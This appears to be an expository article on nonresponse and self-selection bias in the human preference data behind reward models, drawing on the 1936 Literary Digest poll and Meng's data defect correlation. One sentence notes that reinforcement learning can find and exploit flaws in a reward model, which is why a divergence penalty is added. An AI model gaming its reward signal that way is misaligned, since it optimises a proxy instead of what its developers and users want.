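# Nonresponse bias in large human preference datasets

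## Preference data, reward models and the people who do not answer

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ, on the matter asked, from the people who do not. Pollsters have known about it for most of a century. It now also matters in artificial intelligence, because companies that build language models ask large numbers of people which of two AI responses is better and train their models on the answers. These people took a paid job, volunteered, or happened to click a button in a chat product, so they are not a random sample of the public. A dataset with hundreds of thousands of their judgements can still misrepresent what people in general prefer, and its size makes the results look more accurate than they are.

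### The Literary Digest poll of 1936

The best-known case of nonresponse bias is the *Literary Digest*'s forecast of the 1936 American presidential election. The weekly magazine mailed about 10 million postcard ballots, mostly to people listed in telephone directories and car registers. About 24 percent came back; an online textbook at Runestone Academy gives the exact count as 2,376,523. From these the magazine put Alf Landon, the Republican governor of Kansas, at 54 percent and President Franklin Roosevelt at 41. (Accounts that give Landon 57 percent leave out the minor candidates.) Roosevelt won by 60.8 percent to 36.5, according to the Wisconsin Historical Society's *That's The Ticket*. Landon won 8 electoral votes; the ballots had pointed to 370, as Chance, Kerr and Palmer note in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*.

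The editors had some warning that their returns leaned Republican. History Matters' *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* reprints their final announcement, which presents the returns as "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". There they recall that in 1932 too few ballots came back from Democrats in Massachusetts and Rhode Island, and that they overruled their own count for those two states. They decided against doing so again in 1936. Chance and colleagues find that the 1928 poll had also overstated the Republican share in every state. That error bothered few people because a Republican won that year.

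Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, attributes more of the poll's error to nonresponse than to its mailing list. Textbooks usually blame the list, because people with cars and telephones in the Depression were better off and supposedly voted Republican. Lusinchi used a Gallup poll from May 1937 that had asked people whether they received a *Digest* ballot and whether they sent it in. Among the 764 voters who had received one, Roosevelt had 56.6 percent of the two-party vote after weighting, so the *Digest* would have predicted the right winner if all of them had replied. But he had only 42.9 percent among those who returned the ballot, against 60.9 percent among those who did not. His true two-party share was 62.5 percent, so the forecast missed by 19.6 points, of which Lusinchi assigns 5.9 to the list and 13.7 to nonresponse.

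That split is less certain than its decimals suggest. The political scientist Peverill Squire used the same Gallup poll in 1988 and found nearly the reverse, attributing 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse. Lusinchi fairly objects that Squire left the data unweighted, although 64 percent of the ballot recipients in the poll claimed to have returned their ballots and the actual return rate was 24 percent. Lusinchi's own weighting is also weak, because no record exists of how the nonrespondents voted and he applies correction factors derived from the respondents to them. Gallup's interviewers were also filling quotas instead of drawing names at random.

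In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, a student named Don Cahalan telephoned a random sample from the *Digest*'s list shortly after the election. People on the list had voted much like the city as a whole, which split evenly, but Landon's supporters were twice as likely as Roosevelt's to have returned the ballot. In Chicago, Scranton and Allentown, where the magazine had mailed ballots to registered voters, few people replied and Landon still led. Nonresponse is therefore more likely to be the main cause of the error, though nobody can say exactly how many points it accounted for.

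George Gallup forecast the *Digest*'s result before it appeared, using a sample of about 3,000 people. According to DePaul University's *Forecasting the 1936 Presidential Election*, he expected the magazine to give Roosevelt 44 percent, and it gave him 43. The *Digest* collected millions of ballots, nearly 800 times the size of Gallup's sample, and got practically the same wrong number he had predicted.

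### From comparisons to a trained language model

A comparison is one person's recorded judgement that one AI response to a prompt is better than another. A rater is anyone who supplies such judgements, whether a paid worker, a volunteer or a product user, and the rater pool is everyone whose judgements are in a given dataset. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual screen, which shows two responses and a scale from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. A five-point scale allows a tie, but an eight-point scale does not. Some products show ordinary users two answers and ask which is better. Developers commonly reduce each judgement to which response won before they train on it. The winning response may still be incorrect, because the rater only judged it better than the other one.

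A reward model is a model that learns from comparisons to give each response a score, so that the score predicts which response people prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, set out the standard construction. Engineers take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, r. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the choices:

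P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of one point gives response A a 73 percent chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88 percent. The formula can also estimate score differences from raters' choices. If 60 percent of raters pick A, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between scores matter.

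Training adjusts the model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as the formula allows. This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes it. The same text says that a reward model is a proxy, not an absolute measuring device. The formula includes the prompt and the two responses but nothing about the rater. If 60 percent of the pool picks A, the score gap between A and B is 0.41, regardless of which raters make up that 60 percent.

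The language model then learns to score highly. It writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards the kinds of response that scored well. Left alone, this process can find flaws in the reward model and exploit them, so engineers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The quantity they maximise is

average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model),

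where the divergence is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and τ sets how heavily it counts. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A newer route, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. The choice of route matters little for the present subject, because both start from the judgements of the same raters.

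### Samples, errors and absences

Survey statisticians begin with the target population, the people whose average answer they want to know. For preference data this might be the adults of a country or the users of a product, and the right answer can differ between these two populations. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on automated raters, formally defines the target as each person's probability of preferring the second of two responses to a prompt, averaged over the population. If each person has a fixed opinion, this average is the share p of the population that prefers the second response.

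In a simple random sample, every group of n people is equally likely to be chosen, and everyone chosen answers. The share who hold an opinion in such a sample equals the population share, p, on average. Its typical distance from p is the standard error, which is √(p(1−p)/n) when the sample is a small part of the population. *Judging with Confidence* proves the corresponding result for raters drawn independently from the population. The margin of error printed in newspapers is usually 1.96 standard errors, and the estimate falls within that distance of p about 95 times in 100. When opinion is evenly split, the margin is about 5 points for 400 people, 1 point for 10,000, and a tenth of a point for a million.

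For the *Digest*'s ballots, the same formula gives a margin of 0.06 points. The actual miss was about 300 times larger. The formula is correct, but it measures only random sampling error, which accounted for little of the *Digest*'s miss.

Nonresponse is distinct from coverage error and self-selection. Coverage error arises when the sampling frame, the list from which samplers draw, omits part of the target population. Nonresponse occurs after the sample is drawn. Sometimes a whole person is missing: of the people in Cahalan's sample, 8 percent refused and 12 percent could not be reached. Other people take part but skip a question, as 3.6 percent of Gallup's interviewees did in 1937 when he asked about their vote. A rater who skips a difficult pair of responses leaves the same kind of gap in the data. In self-selection, no one draws a sample. A website or app invites its visitors, and they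 decide whether to take part.

The bias that nonresponse causes depends on why people do not answer. Suppose that young people answer less often than old people, but that within each age group those who answer think like those who do not. An analyst who knows the population's ages can then correct the estimate by giving more weight to each young person's answer. Statisticians call this "missing at random", an unhelpful name because the absences are random only within each group. The problem is harder when whether people answer depends on what their answer would be, even among people with the same recorded traits ("missing not at random"). Giving some groups more weight does not remove this bias, because the people who answered think differently from those in their own group who did not.

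The *Digest* poll looks like the harder case. Lusinchi compared the return rates of Landon's and Roosevelt's voters among people with the same possessions. Of those with both a car and a telephone, 34.5 percent of Landon's voters returned the card, against 16.9 percent of Roosevelt's. Of those with neither, the rates were 40.5 and 24.5 percent. Landon's voters had the higher return rate in all four ownership groups and all seven occupational groups, though many of the groups are small and several of the differences could be chance. Lusinchi's explanation is that people angry at Roosevelt's New Deal used the poll to express their anger. Correcting for car and telephone ownership would still have left too many Landon voters in every group. Craiu, Gong and Meng (2022) similarly argue in *Six Statistical Senses* that nonresponse to surveys on the 2016 American election was not random.

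The boundary between the two cases depends on what information the data include. The *Digest* also knew how its respondents said they had voted in 1932. Roosevelt won 48 percent of the vote by their account, but his actual share was 57 percent. Past vote is much more closely related to present vote than telephone ownership is, so the magazine could have used it to reduce the error, but didn't.

### Refusal, lack of access and self-selection

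Most people who are missing from a preference dataset are not nonrespondents in the strict sense, because nobody ever drew a sample that included them. A nurse who has never heard of a rating platform has refused nothing. Survey textbooks would file her under coverage, or under self-selection if she could have joined and never thought of it. For the size of the error the label makes no difference:

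error = (share of the population that is absent) × (average among the present − average among the absent)

On the *Digest*'s mailing list 76.2 percent were absent, and Roosevelt's share was 42.9 percent among the present and 60.9 percent among the absent. Multiplying the absent share by the gap between the two groups gives −13.7 points, exactly the part of the error that Lusinchi attributes to nonresponse. The formula also works for the whole electorate. About 5 percent of the 45.6 million voters are in the count, and Roosevelt's share among the other 95 percent must have been about 63.5 percent to produce the election result. That gives −19.6 points, the full error. The calculation is the same whether the absent threw the card away or never received one, so refusal, lack of access and self-selection can be analysed in the same way, even though they call for different remedies. In 2018 the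 statistician Xiao-Li Meng re-expressed the gap between present and absent as the data defect correlation, which is the correlation between being in the data and the answer one would give.

Survey statisticians worked out this arithmetic for polls, and extending it to the raters behind reward models is largely an inference. It holds for any population and any numerical answer, including "prefers response A", but it cannot show how large the gap is in a real rater pool. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) is one published paper that connects the two. It uses PRISM, a dataset in which people judged responses from many language models, and simulates a skewed sample by picking rejected responses about twice as often as the others. The error in average satisfaction was about as large as that of a typical opt-in online survey panel, even though the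 correlation that produced it was only 0.029. However, the skew was artificial, and the paper is about evaluating AI systems, not training reward models.

Researchers in the field still trust large samples. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) draws on 16,038 crowdsourced preference labels and describes its method as giving "an unbiased estimate of real-world human preference" because it aggregates many diverse people. Aggregation reduces the noise of individual judgements, but it does not correct for the absence of people who did not respond.

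More than two million self-selected respondents to a 1936 poll put Roosevelt behind. A random sample of 400 voters would almost certainly have put him ahead, with a margin of error below 5 points, if all of them had answered. Developers who rely on preference data likewise have to ask when a million comparisons are less informative than a few hundred from a random sample would be.

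## An exact formula for the error of a sample average

A poll's error exactly equals the share of people missing from it times the gap between the average answers of those present and those missing, but this formula doesn't show how much a larger dataset would help. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) rewrites the error so that the size of the data and the skew in who is included are separate factors. An agency had asked Meng whether to trust a survey of 5 percent of a population or an administrative file covering 80 percent. The answer depends on how far the file is from a random sample, and he needed a way to measure that.

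### From averages to a correlation

Number the people in the target population from 1 to N. Each person has an answer G, which is 1 if she prefers response A and 0 if she does not. (Any other numerical answer works as well.) Each person also has an indicator R, which is 1 if her answer is in the data and 0 if it is not. The indicators record the outcome of the whole selection mechanism, meaning everything that decides whether an answer reaches the data, from recruitment to filtering. The average in the data is then

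sample average = (sum of R × G) / (sum of R),

where both sums run over the whole population, because absent people add zero to each.

Divide the top and the bottom by N, and both sums become population averages, E(RG) and E(R). E(R) is the sampling fraction, f = n/N. The true average is E(G), so the error is

E(RG)/E(R) − E(G) = [E(RG) − E(R) × E(G)] / E(R).

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which measures how much they rise and fall together. The error is therefore Cov(R, G)/E(R). In *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*, Meng (2022) traces this step to a 1954 paper by Hartley and Ross on a different problem, the bias of ratios.

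A covariance equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. R takes only the values 0 and 1 and averages f, so its standard deviation is √(f(1−f)). Dividing that by f leaves √((1−f)/f), and the result is Meng's identity:

error = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

Here ρ, the data defect correlation, is the correlation between R and G across the whole population. Meng treats it as the measure of data quality. If A's supporters are more likely to take part than other people, ρ is positive and the data overstate support for A.

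The middle factor measures data quantity. It is the square root of the number of people missing from the data for each person included. The factor is zero when the data cover everyone, about 10 when they cover 1 percent of the population, and about 100 when they cover 0.01 percent. Because it depends on the share of the population covered, a million answers make it much smaller for a small population than for a large one.

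The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of the answers in the population, which Meng calls "problem difficulty". If everybody agrees, σ is zero and one respondent is enough. For a yes/no question, σ is √(p(1−p)), where p is the share who say yes. It peaks at 0.5 when opinion is evenly split and is still 0.49 when the split is 60 to 40.

The derivation uses only algebra. Each E is an average over a fixed list of people, and the identity doesn't require random sampling. It holds even if the same people would take part every time the data were collected. Meng describes it as "truly free of any mathematical or probabilistic assumption".

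### Ten people

Take a population of ten people, six of whom prefer response A. Four of the ten are in the data.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A (G) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| In the data (R) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both (R × G) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

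Three of the four people in the data prefer A, so the sample average is 0.75. The true average is 0.6, so the error is 0.15.

For the other side of the identity, the covariance is 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.06. R and G each have a standard deviation of √0.24, or 0.49, so ρ is 0.06/0.24 = 0.25. The quantity factor is √(0.6/0.4) = 1.22. The product is 0.25 × 1.22 × 0.49 = 0.15, which matches the first side.

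The older formula agrees. Three of the six absent people prefer A, so the gap between present and absent is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and multiplying by the absent share of 0.6 gives 0.15 again. (The gap equals ρ here only because R and G happen to have the same standard deviation.)

### The data defect index and random sampling

The correlation describes one dataset after the fact. To judge a way of collecting data, one has to average over the datasets it might have produced. Positive and negative correlations would cancel in a plain average, so Meng squares them first. The data defect index is the expected value of ρ² over the selection mechanism, and it gives the mean squared error of the sample average:

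mean squared error = index × ((1−f)/f) × σ²

In an earlier paper, he used the name for the plain average of ρ. He changed the definition because the plain average is zero whenever everyone has an equal chance of selection, which hides the effect of the population's size.

The example of the ten people shows what the index measures. A simple random sample of four of them is equally likely to be any of the 210 possible groups of four.

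| People preferring A in the sample | Number of such samples | Sample average | ρ | ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 24 | 0.25 | −0.58 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.444 |

Over the 210 samples, ρ averages zero and ρ² averages 0.111, or 1/9. In general, the index of a simple random sample is 1/(N−1). This follows from the textbook variance of the average of a simple random sample, which is ((1−f)/n) × (N/(N−1)) × σ². Setting this equal to the mean squared error above, cancelling (1−f) and σ², and replacing n with fN leaves 1/(N−1).

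A typical ρ under random sampling is therefore about 1/√N. For ten people, that is about a third, so the pool with a ρ of 0.25 is no more lopsided than chance alone would make it. For the roughly 140 million Americans who voted in 2016, it is about 0.00008. In a large population, random sampling keeps the correlation between whether people take part and how they answer tiny, though it doesn't eliminate it, for every question and at every sampling fraction.

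A self-selected sample could match this only if people's decisions to take part were as unrelated to their answers as coin tosses. Meng points out that the coin need not be fair. He thinks it would take a miracle for self-selection to achieve this in a population as large as the American electorate.

Unlike the identity, the index is an expected value, so it needs a source of randomness. In his 2022 comments, Meng distinguishes three kinds of probability that can supply it. "Design" probability is randomness that researchers introduce themselves, for instance by drawing names by lot. The figure of 1/(N−1) assumes this kind of randomness, which is absent when raters sign up or click a button by choice. An analyst may instead suppose that nature gave each person some chance of taking part, which Meng calls "divine" probability. The statistical model she uses to estimate those chances supplies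 only "device" probability, a tool that nobody has to believe in literally. She can also treat participation as fixed, in which case the index is the ρ² of her dataset.

### Why a small correlation is not small

Correlations can run from −1 to 1, but for a yes/no question the data defect correlation usually cannot come close to 1. That limit matters when judging a value such as 0.05, which would attract little notice in most fields. Meng cites another statistician, Senn, who called a correlation of −0.05 "extremely modest" in a similar setting.

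Suppose that 1 percent of a population is in the data and opinion is evenly split. The worst possible dataset contains only people who prefer A. Its average is 1 and its error is 0.5, so the identity becomes 0.5 = ρ × √99 × 0.5, which gives ρ = 1/√99, or about 0.1005. This is the largest ρ possible for a dataset of that size. R cannot correlate strongly with opinion because it is zero for 99 of every 100 people, whatever they prefer.

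The general limits depend on the odds of a yes, O = p/(1−p), and on the number of absent people per person present, D = (1−f)/f:

−min(√(D/O), √(O/D)) ≤ ρ ≤ min(√(O × D), 1/√(O × D))

For samples of four from the ten people they are −1 and 0.67, the extreme values in the table of samples.

For yes/no answers, ρ also translates into rates of participation. Meng shows that

ρ = (participation rate among yes − participation rate among no) × √(p(1−p) / (f(1−f))).

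If 1 percent of the population is in the data and half the population prefers A, a ρ of 0.05 means that about 1.5 percent of A's supporters take part and 0.5 percent of everyone else. A's share in the data is then 75 percent. A ρ of 0.005 means participation rates of 1.05 and 0.95 percent, and A's share in the data is 52.5 percent. That difference of 0.1 percentage points in participation produces an error of 2.5 points because it is a tenth of the overall participation rate.

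The limits on ρ tighten further as the sampling fraction falls. For example, 10,000 raters might each give one answer in a country of 250 million adults who are evenly split between two responses. Even if all 10,000 chose the same response, ρ would be only 0.0063. A ρ one-tenth that size would move the estimate by 5 percentage points. A simple random sample of the same size would typically have a ρ of about 0.00006 and an error of half a percentage point.

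The same bias therefore corresponds to different values of ρ in datasets with different coverage. A sample that puts A at 52.5 percent when the truth is 50 has a ρ of 0.005 if it covers 1 percent of the population, and 0.0005 if it covers 0.01 percent. The statistician Roderick Little raised a related objection in 2023. According to Ricottone's notes on *The “Law of Large Populations” Does Not Herald a Paradigm Shift*, Little held that ρ cannot be a universal constant, because it must change with population size if all else is equal. He suggested that the simple difference between selected and unselected people may be easier to understand.

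The two forms are algebraically equivalent, since ρ equals the gap between the averages of those present in the sample and those absent from it, multiplied by √(f(1−f))/σ. The dispute is about whether ρ or the gap varies less from one study to the next. Meng expects ρ to vary less, because a correlation is already standardised for the averages and spreads of the data. State-by-state election surveys are a weak test of this. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) analyses a large 2024 survey in which the sampling fraction ranged only from 0.0002 to 0.0006. Over such a narrow range, a steady gap and a steady ρ are hard to tell apart.

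### Why the data cannot reveal their own defect

Nobody can compute ρ from a dataset, because everyone in it has R = 1 and a correlation requires both quantities to vary. If someone could, the identity would give the error, and subtracting that error from the average of any biased sample would recover the true average.

An analyst who sees only the four answers in the ten-person example knows that three people prefer A and one does not. If all six absent people prefer A, ρ is −0.41 and the data understate A's support. If none of them does, ρ is 0.80. The four answers are equally consistent with these two cases and every case in between. Knowing the sampling fraction limits the possible values of ρ but does not determine which is correct. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for samples of this kind, also concludes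 that ρ cannot be identified without further information or modelling assumptions.

The simplest outside information is the truth itself. Once an election has been counted, one can solve the identity for ρ:

ρ = error / (√((1−f)/f) × σ)

The *Literary Digest*'s 1936 poll counted ballots from about 5 percent of voters and underestimated Roosevelt's share by 19.6 points, which gives a correlation of about −0.09. If every ballot in the poll had gone to Landon, the correlation would have been −0.30.

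Chooi did the same calculation for the 2024 presidential election using the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. Among respondents whom public records confirmed as voters, the average ρ across states was −0.0030 for voting for Donald Trump and +0.0013 for voting for Kamala Harris. These figures are not equal and opposite because respondents could also be undecided or favour someone else. The defect therefore differed between two questions about the same contest in the same survey.

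When the true average is unknown, researchers may be able to estimate the error using ρ from an earlier study of the same kind. Chooi corrected the 2024 figures using the average ρ for Trump from the 2016 election, which reduced the typical error in a state from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because the correlations were similar in the two elections, and Chooi warns that they may be different in the next one.

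Researchers can also contact people who did not respond, as Don Cahalan did by telephone in Cedar Rapids. *Survey Statistics* (2025) introduces a newer technique that uses randomised response instruments. The pollster randomly varies something that affects whether people respond but not what they think, such as how insistent the invitation is. If the average answer shifts with the response rate, then whether people respond depends on their answer. Chooi reports that the political scientist Michael Bailey has used this method to calculate data defect correlations from an Ipsos poll.

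Preference data are harder to check than election polls because there is no official count of what share of the public prefers one chatbot's answer to another's. To find out, someone would have to show the same pair of responses to a random sample of the public and get most of that sample to reply.

### True answers, and one question at a time

The identity applies only if the recorded answers are the true ones. Meng adds that everyone in the data must belong to the target population. A rater who clicks without reading violates the first condition, and a rater in another country violates the second if the target population is American adults.

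In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) use two invented surveys to show how wrong answers affect the calculated ρ. In both, half the population is vaccinated. In the first, an interviewer questions a perfect random sample but is so intimidating that everybody claims to be vaccinated. The true correlation between being in the sample and being vaccinated is about zero, yet solving the identity for ρ gives a large value. In the second, only vaccinated people respond, but the question is so confusing that half of them say they are unvaccinated. The survey happens to report the correct figure, 50 percent, so the calculated ρ is near zero despite severe selection. A ρ calculated from a known true value therefore measures total error, and it can be attributed to selection only if the answers are accurate.

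Critics had used Meng's measure to fault a large COVID-19 survey that Reinhart and Tibshirani ran, so the two had a stake in the argument. Their examples are arithmetic, though, and are valid either way. Meng had also said in 2018 that the identity does not account for false answers.

Their other objection is that ρ can rise over time without the survey getting worse at reaching people. They imagine a population split into two equal groups. In the first group, 2 percent of people answer a survey. In the second, only 0.5 percent do, and people are half as likely to be vaccinated. The response rates stay fixed while vaccination spreads. With 30,000 respondents from 250 million people, ρ is about 0.0006 when a tenth of the first group is vaccinated and about 0.003 when nine tenths are.

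A dataset with a large ρ can still be useful for other purposes. Reinhart and Tibshirani's survey badly overstated national vaccination rates, but on 27 March 2021 it ranked the American states by vaccination rate about as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000 people would have. The identity concerns the error of an average, and a bias that all the states share need not change their ranking.

Meng argues that data quality depends on the purpose of the analysis, the estimator and which records the analyst includes. Chooi's figures illustrate the effect of the choice of records. With all respondents included, instead of only confirmed voters, the average ρ was −0.0044 for Trump and close to zero for Harris. Meng leaves open how to define the index for anything other than averages, such as the largest value in a population.

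A dataset therefore has no single quality score. This matters for preference data because each prompt with its two responses is a separate question with its own ρ. The same raters may closely match the public on which of two recipes is easier to follow but differ greatly from it on which of two answers about immigration is fairer.

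## What sample size is worth when selection is biased

Meng's identity can also express the effect of biased selection as a bias-adjusted effective sample size, n_eff, which is the number of randomly chosen respondents who would give an answer as accurate as the existing data. A developer deciding whether to pay for another hundred thousand comparisons would find this number easier to interpret than a data defect correlation of 0.05.

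### Counting a biased sample in random respondents

To find n_eff, set the mean squared error of the biased data equal to that of a simple random sample of n_eff people. The biased data have a mean squared error of index × ((1−f)/f) × σ², where the index is the data defect index. A random sample that is small beside the population has one of σ²/n_eff. The σ² cancels, leaving

n_eff ≈ f / ((1−f) × index) ≈ f / ((1−f)ρ²).

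The second step replaces the index with the ρ² of a single dataset. The two are nearly equal when the population is large and there is real selection bias.

In Meng's example, a dataset covers half of a population with a ρ of 0.05. Since f/(1−f) is 1 and ρ² is 1/400, n_eff is 400. The answers of half of the eligible American voters in 2016, about 115 million people, would therefore be worth at most 400 random ones. If opinion is evenly split, the identity gives an error of 0.05 × 1 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points, which is also the standard error of a random sample of 400. This error comes from a mild skew in participation, with 52.5 percent of response A's supporters taking part and 47.5 percent of everyone else.

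In lecture slides on big data, the biostatistician Thomas Louis compares a self-selected web sample with the same ρ to 100 random respondents. To match them, the web sample must cover 20 percent of the population, which is 10 million people in a country of 50 million. With a ρ of 0.005, a sample covering 1 percent of a population is worth 404 random respondents, and Meng points out in his 2022 comments that this holds whatever the population's size.

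The formula has a simpler form. By the identity, (1−f)ρ²/f equals the squared error divided by σ², so

n_eff ≈ σ² / error².

When opinion is evenly split, a dataset with an error of 1 percentage point is worth a random sample of 2,500 people. With an error of 5 points it is worth 100, and with an error of 10 points it is worth 25. The *Literary Digest* missed Roosevelt's share in 1936 by 19.6 points, so its 2.4 million ballots were worth about six randomly chosen voters.

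Survey reports often include another "effective sample size", which goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish. It measures how much random error weighting some respondents more than others adds. Kawano and colleagues note that it doesn't account for the remaining selection bias, so a dataset could have a Kish size in the hundreds of thousands and a bias-adjusted size of 400.

The value of n_eff also depends on what the data are used for. Critics of the COVID-19 survey that Reinhart and Tibshirani ran calculated that its 250,000 weekly responses were worth 20 random ones for estimating the national vaccination rate. Reinhart and Tibshirani reply that 20 people could not rank 50 states. In their simulations, a random sample needed more than 70,000 people to rank the states as accurately as the survey did early in the vaccination campaign, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer.

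### Narrow intervals around the wrong value

Meng guesses that the late polls of the 2016 presidential race together reached up to 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2,315,570 people. If opinion is evenly split and ρ is 0.005, about the size he estimates for Donald Trump's supporters that year, the error is 0.005 × √99 × 0.5, or 2.5 points. A researcher who treats the data as a random sample will calculate a standard error of 0.5/√2,315,570, or 0.033 points, and report an interval of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The true value lies about 75 standard errors from the estimate. Even if ρ were 0.001, it would lie more than 15 standard errors away.

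Meng calls this the big data paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." He means that the result defies untrained intuition, not that it is a mathematical paradox. More data need not make the estimate worse, but they narrow a confidence interval that is centred on the wrong value.

The table gives results for raters drawn at random from a pool in which 52.5 percent prefer response A, while the public is evenly split. The interval extends two standard errors on each side of the estimate, and the typical total error is the square root of the mean squared error.

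| Answers | Half-width of interval (points) | Typical total error (points) | Chance that the interval contains the truth | Worth in random respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5.6 | 93% | 80 |
| 400 | 5 | 3.5 | 84% | 200 |
| 1,600 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 50% | 320 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.1% | 385 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0% | 400 |

The first few hundred answers improve the estimate substantially, because random error is still larger than the bias. The dataset can never be worth more than 400 random respondents, which is σ² divided by the squared bias. Going from 10,000 answers to a million therefore adds the equivalent of only 15 random respondents. Meng observes that small samples offer some protection because their confidence intervals are often wide enough to include the true value.

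Ordinary election polls do far better than Meng's example. *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, describes a study of polls from 1998 to 2014 in which Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman found that the true error was about twice what the reported margins implied. According to the post, these polls were neither true random samples nor the worst cases that Meng describes.

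### The law of large populations

Dividing the error in Meng's identity by the standard error of a simple random sample of the same size gives

error / standard error = ρ√(N−1).

The right-hand side now contains the population size instead of the number of answers. For 231,557,000 eligible voters and a ρ of 0.005, the formula gives 76, which agrees with the direct calculation.

Population size hardly matters for random samples, because their typical ρ shrinks as 1/√N and cancels the growth of √(N−1). If selection is biased and ρ stays the same as the population grows, the error, measured in standard errors, grows with √N. This is Meng's law of large populations. Meng calculates that at a ρ of 0.005, a survey could miss by as much as 18 standard errors in California, where about 14 million people voted in 2016, but by only about 6 in Oklahoma, where 1.4 million did.

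Meng tested the law on a large 2016 survey by comparing states. If the law holds, the logarithm of the error, measured in standard errors, should rise with the logarithm of the number of voters at a slope of 0.5. Without selection bias, the slope should be about zero. He found a slope of 0.44 for Trump (standard error 0.09) and 0.15 for Hillary Clinton (standard error 0.16). Chooi repeated the test on the 2024 edition and again found a slope near 0.5 for Trump, both among all respondents and among likely voters. The slope for Trump was not close to 0.5 among people whom public records confirmed as voters.

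These slopes are weaker evidence than they look, because coverage in 2024 was similar in every state and the states with more voters also had more respondents. If the survey understated Trump's support by the same number of points everywhere, the standard error would still be smaller in the larger states, so the same slope of 0.5 would appear even if population size had no effect of its own. Chooi's effective sample sizes fit this explanation, since they lie between 12 and 22 in every state although the actual samples range from 85 people to 4,222. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were equivalent to 19 randomly sampled voters, and the 88 in Wyoming were equivalent to 17. Separating a constant error from a constant ρ would require samples of the same size from populations of different sizes.

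### What stays fixed when the population grows

The law of large populations holds ρ fixed as N grows, and there is reason to doubt that ρ behaves this way. Let p be the share of the population that prefers response A, and Δ the gap in participation rates between A's supporters and everyone else. Putting Meng's formula for ρ in terms of participation rates into the identity gives

error = Δ × p(1−p) / f.

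Now suppose that relative participation rates stay fixed, with A's supporters taking part at 1.05 times the average rate and other people at 0.95 times. Then Δ/f is 0.1. If opinion is evenly split, the error is 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.5 points, regardless of population size. When the sampling fraction f is small, ρ shrinks in proportion to √f.

The two assumptions lead to very different predictions. The table shows them for 10,000 raters from populations of increasing size, starting from the same bias of 2.5 points.

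| Population | Sampling fraction | Error if ρ stays at 0.005 (points) | ρ if relative participation stays fixed (error always 2.5 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 2.5 | 0.0050 |
| 25 million | 0.04% | 12.5 | 0.0010 |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 25 | 0.0005 |
| 400 million | 0.0025% | 50 | 0.00025 |

For ρ to stay at 0.005 in a population of 100 million, A's supporters would have to be three times as likely to take part as other people. In a population of 400 million, all 10,000 raters would have to prefer A. In a larger population, a ρ of 0.005 is impossible, because under Meng's limits that value requires a sample of at least one person in 40,000. There is no obvious reason why someone's willingness to sign up for rating work should depend on the country's population.

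Fixed relative participation is therefore the better assumption for rater pools, which cover a tiny share of any national population. Applying it to rater pools is an inference, since Meng wrote about surveys. The ordinary election polls also support this assumption. In an electorate of 140 million, a true error twice the reported one corresponds to a ρ of about 0.00017, about thirty times smaller than the 0.005 from Meng's much larger survey. A poll of 1,000 people in that electorate could not have a ρ of 0.005 even if every respondent backed the same candidate.

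Meng acknowledges that the data defect index must be tiny when almost nobody is in the data, but he considers that case untypical of big data. A tiny index does not protect a rater pool, because the number of absent people per rater rises as the index falls. He also leaves open whether the index might decline with population size at some intermediate rate. In the formal version of his law, the sampling fraction stays fixed as the population grows, so holding ρ fixed is equivalent to holding relative participation fixed. The two assumptions give different results when an analyst takes ρ from a survey that reached a few people in every ten thousand and applies it to a pool that reached far fewer.

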